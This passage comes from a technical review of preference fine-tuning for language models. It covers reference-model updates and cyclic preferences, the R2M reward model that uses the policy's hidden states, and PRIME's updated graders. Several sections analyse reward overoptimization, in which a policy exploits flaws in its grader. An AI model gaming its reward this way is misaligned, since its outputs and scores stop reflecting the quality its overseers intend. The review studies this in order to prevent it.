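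Updating the reference model only partway toward the policy slows this concentration but may not prevent it. Chen, He and colleagues describe such a reference model as a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight a, and the original reference model, with weight 1 − a. In the two-response example, the first response ends at 72% when a is 0.5 and at 99% when a is 0.9.

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The policy may then keep shifting from one response to the next. With 75% preferences, a fixed reference model and all samples drawn from the current policy, the uniform policy becomes unstable once β falls below about 0.29. If the reference model is continually updated to match the policy exactly, the uniform policy is unstable at any β. Mixing in samples from a fixed source,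 strengthening the penalty or keeping more of the original reference model can restore stability. The team proves similar results for DPO.

They then simulated these equations for 3,000 rounds, using preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. Giving the current policy more weight, or making larger updates, led to wider oscillations in the 118 cases with cyclic preferences and greater concentration in 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking. The simulations did not train a language model. The cycles came from comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and clarity for another, so they may not reflect cycles in people's overall preferences.

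A policy can become concentrated without being overoptimized. When the labels are accurate and people agree on the ranking, a concentrated policy gives the best response more often, though its responses vary less. DICE also replaces the reference model every round, but its labels come from the policy's own reward, so repeated training can concentrate the policy on a mistake.

### A reward model that uses the policy's hidden states

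An explicit reward model normally scores a response from its text alone. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also gives it the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for that text. The paper's method, R2M, adds a small attention module that combines these vectors with the reward model's own. After each policy update, R2M takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores as a preference pair and trains the module and the scoring output on it. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, and nobody supplies new labels.

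The team used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on chat and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR summaries. The table shows results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Chat, length-adjusted win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring output updated, no hidden states | 32.0% | 67.0% |
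| Hidden states added, new module untrained | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the scoring output improved results on chat but made them considerably worse on summaries, whereas R2M improved both. In a similar chat experiment with another algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information.

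R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Since the reward model generated its own labels, the extra information probably came from the policy, which Meta had already trained on human preferences.

R2M is a poor test of whether updating the grader helps when its size is held constant, because its grader depends on two 8-billion-parameter networks instead of one. The second network may improve the grader's judgments even if that network never changes. Using hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would separate the benefit of a second network from the benefit of following the policy's changes. The random-noise test can't separate the two because it removes both.

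Huang, Xia and colleagues also report that R2M policies moved further from the reference model while earning higher rewards, which they interpret as resistance to overoptimization. But the updated grader assigns those rewards, and part of its loss is designed to widen the gaps between scores. The win rates are better evidence of quality, although they don't show whether quality starts to decline at a higher KL divergence.

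### Samples, labels and representations

Fresh samples alone do not reliably help. Zephyr gained almost nothing from new pairs labeled by its raw implicit reward, and the reward model trained on its own labels without hidden states made summaries worse. Fresh samples improve coverage of the policy's current responses, but the grader can still mislabel them.

Fresh labels can correct such mistakes. PRIME's comparison of frozen and updated graders is the clearest evidence, since both started from the same network. However, the experiment involved only tasks with checkable answers, and the policy also received the checking program's results directly. For open-ended writing, new labels have to come from people or another model, such as the larger one that labeled pairs for Apertus.

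Shared representations seem to help a separate grader use the labels it has. PRIME worked better when its grader started as a copy of the policy than when it started as a grader with extra training, and R2M improved when it had access to the policy's hidden states. But DPO still overoptimizes even though its grader shares every parameter with the policy, so sharing can't replace accurate labels for new responses.

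Cui and colleagues also varied the grader's size while updating it with fresh labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with graders of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. A grader twice the policy's size did not improve accuracy, though the program's reward was the same in all three runs and may have hidden some of the graders' differences.
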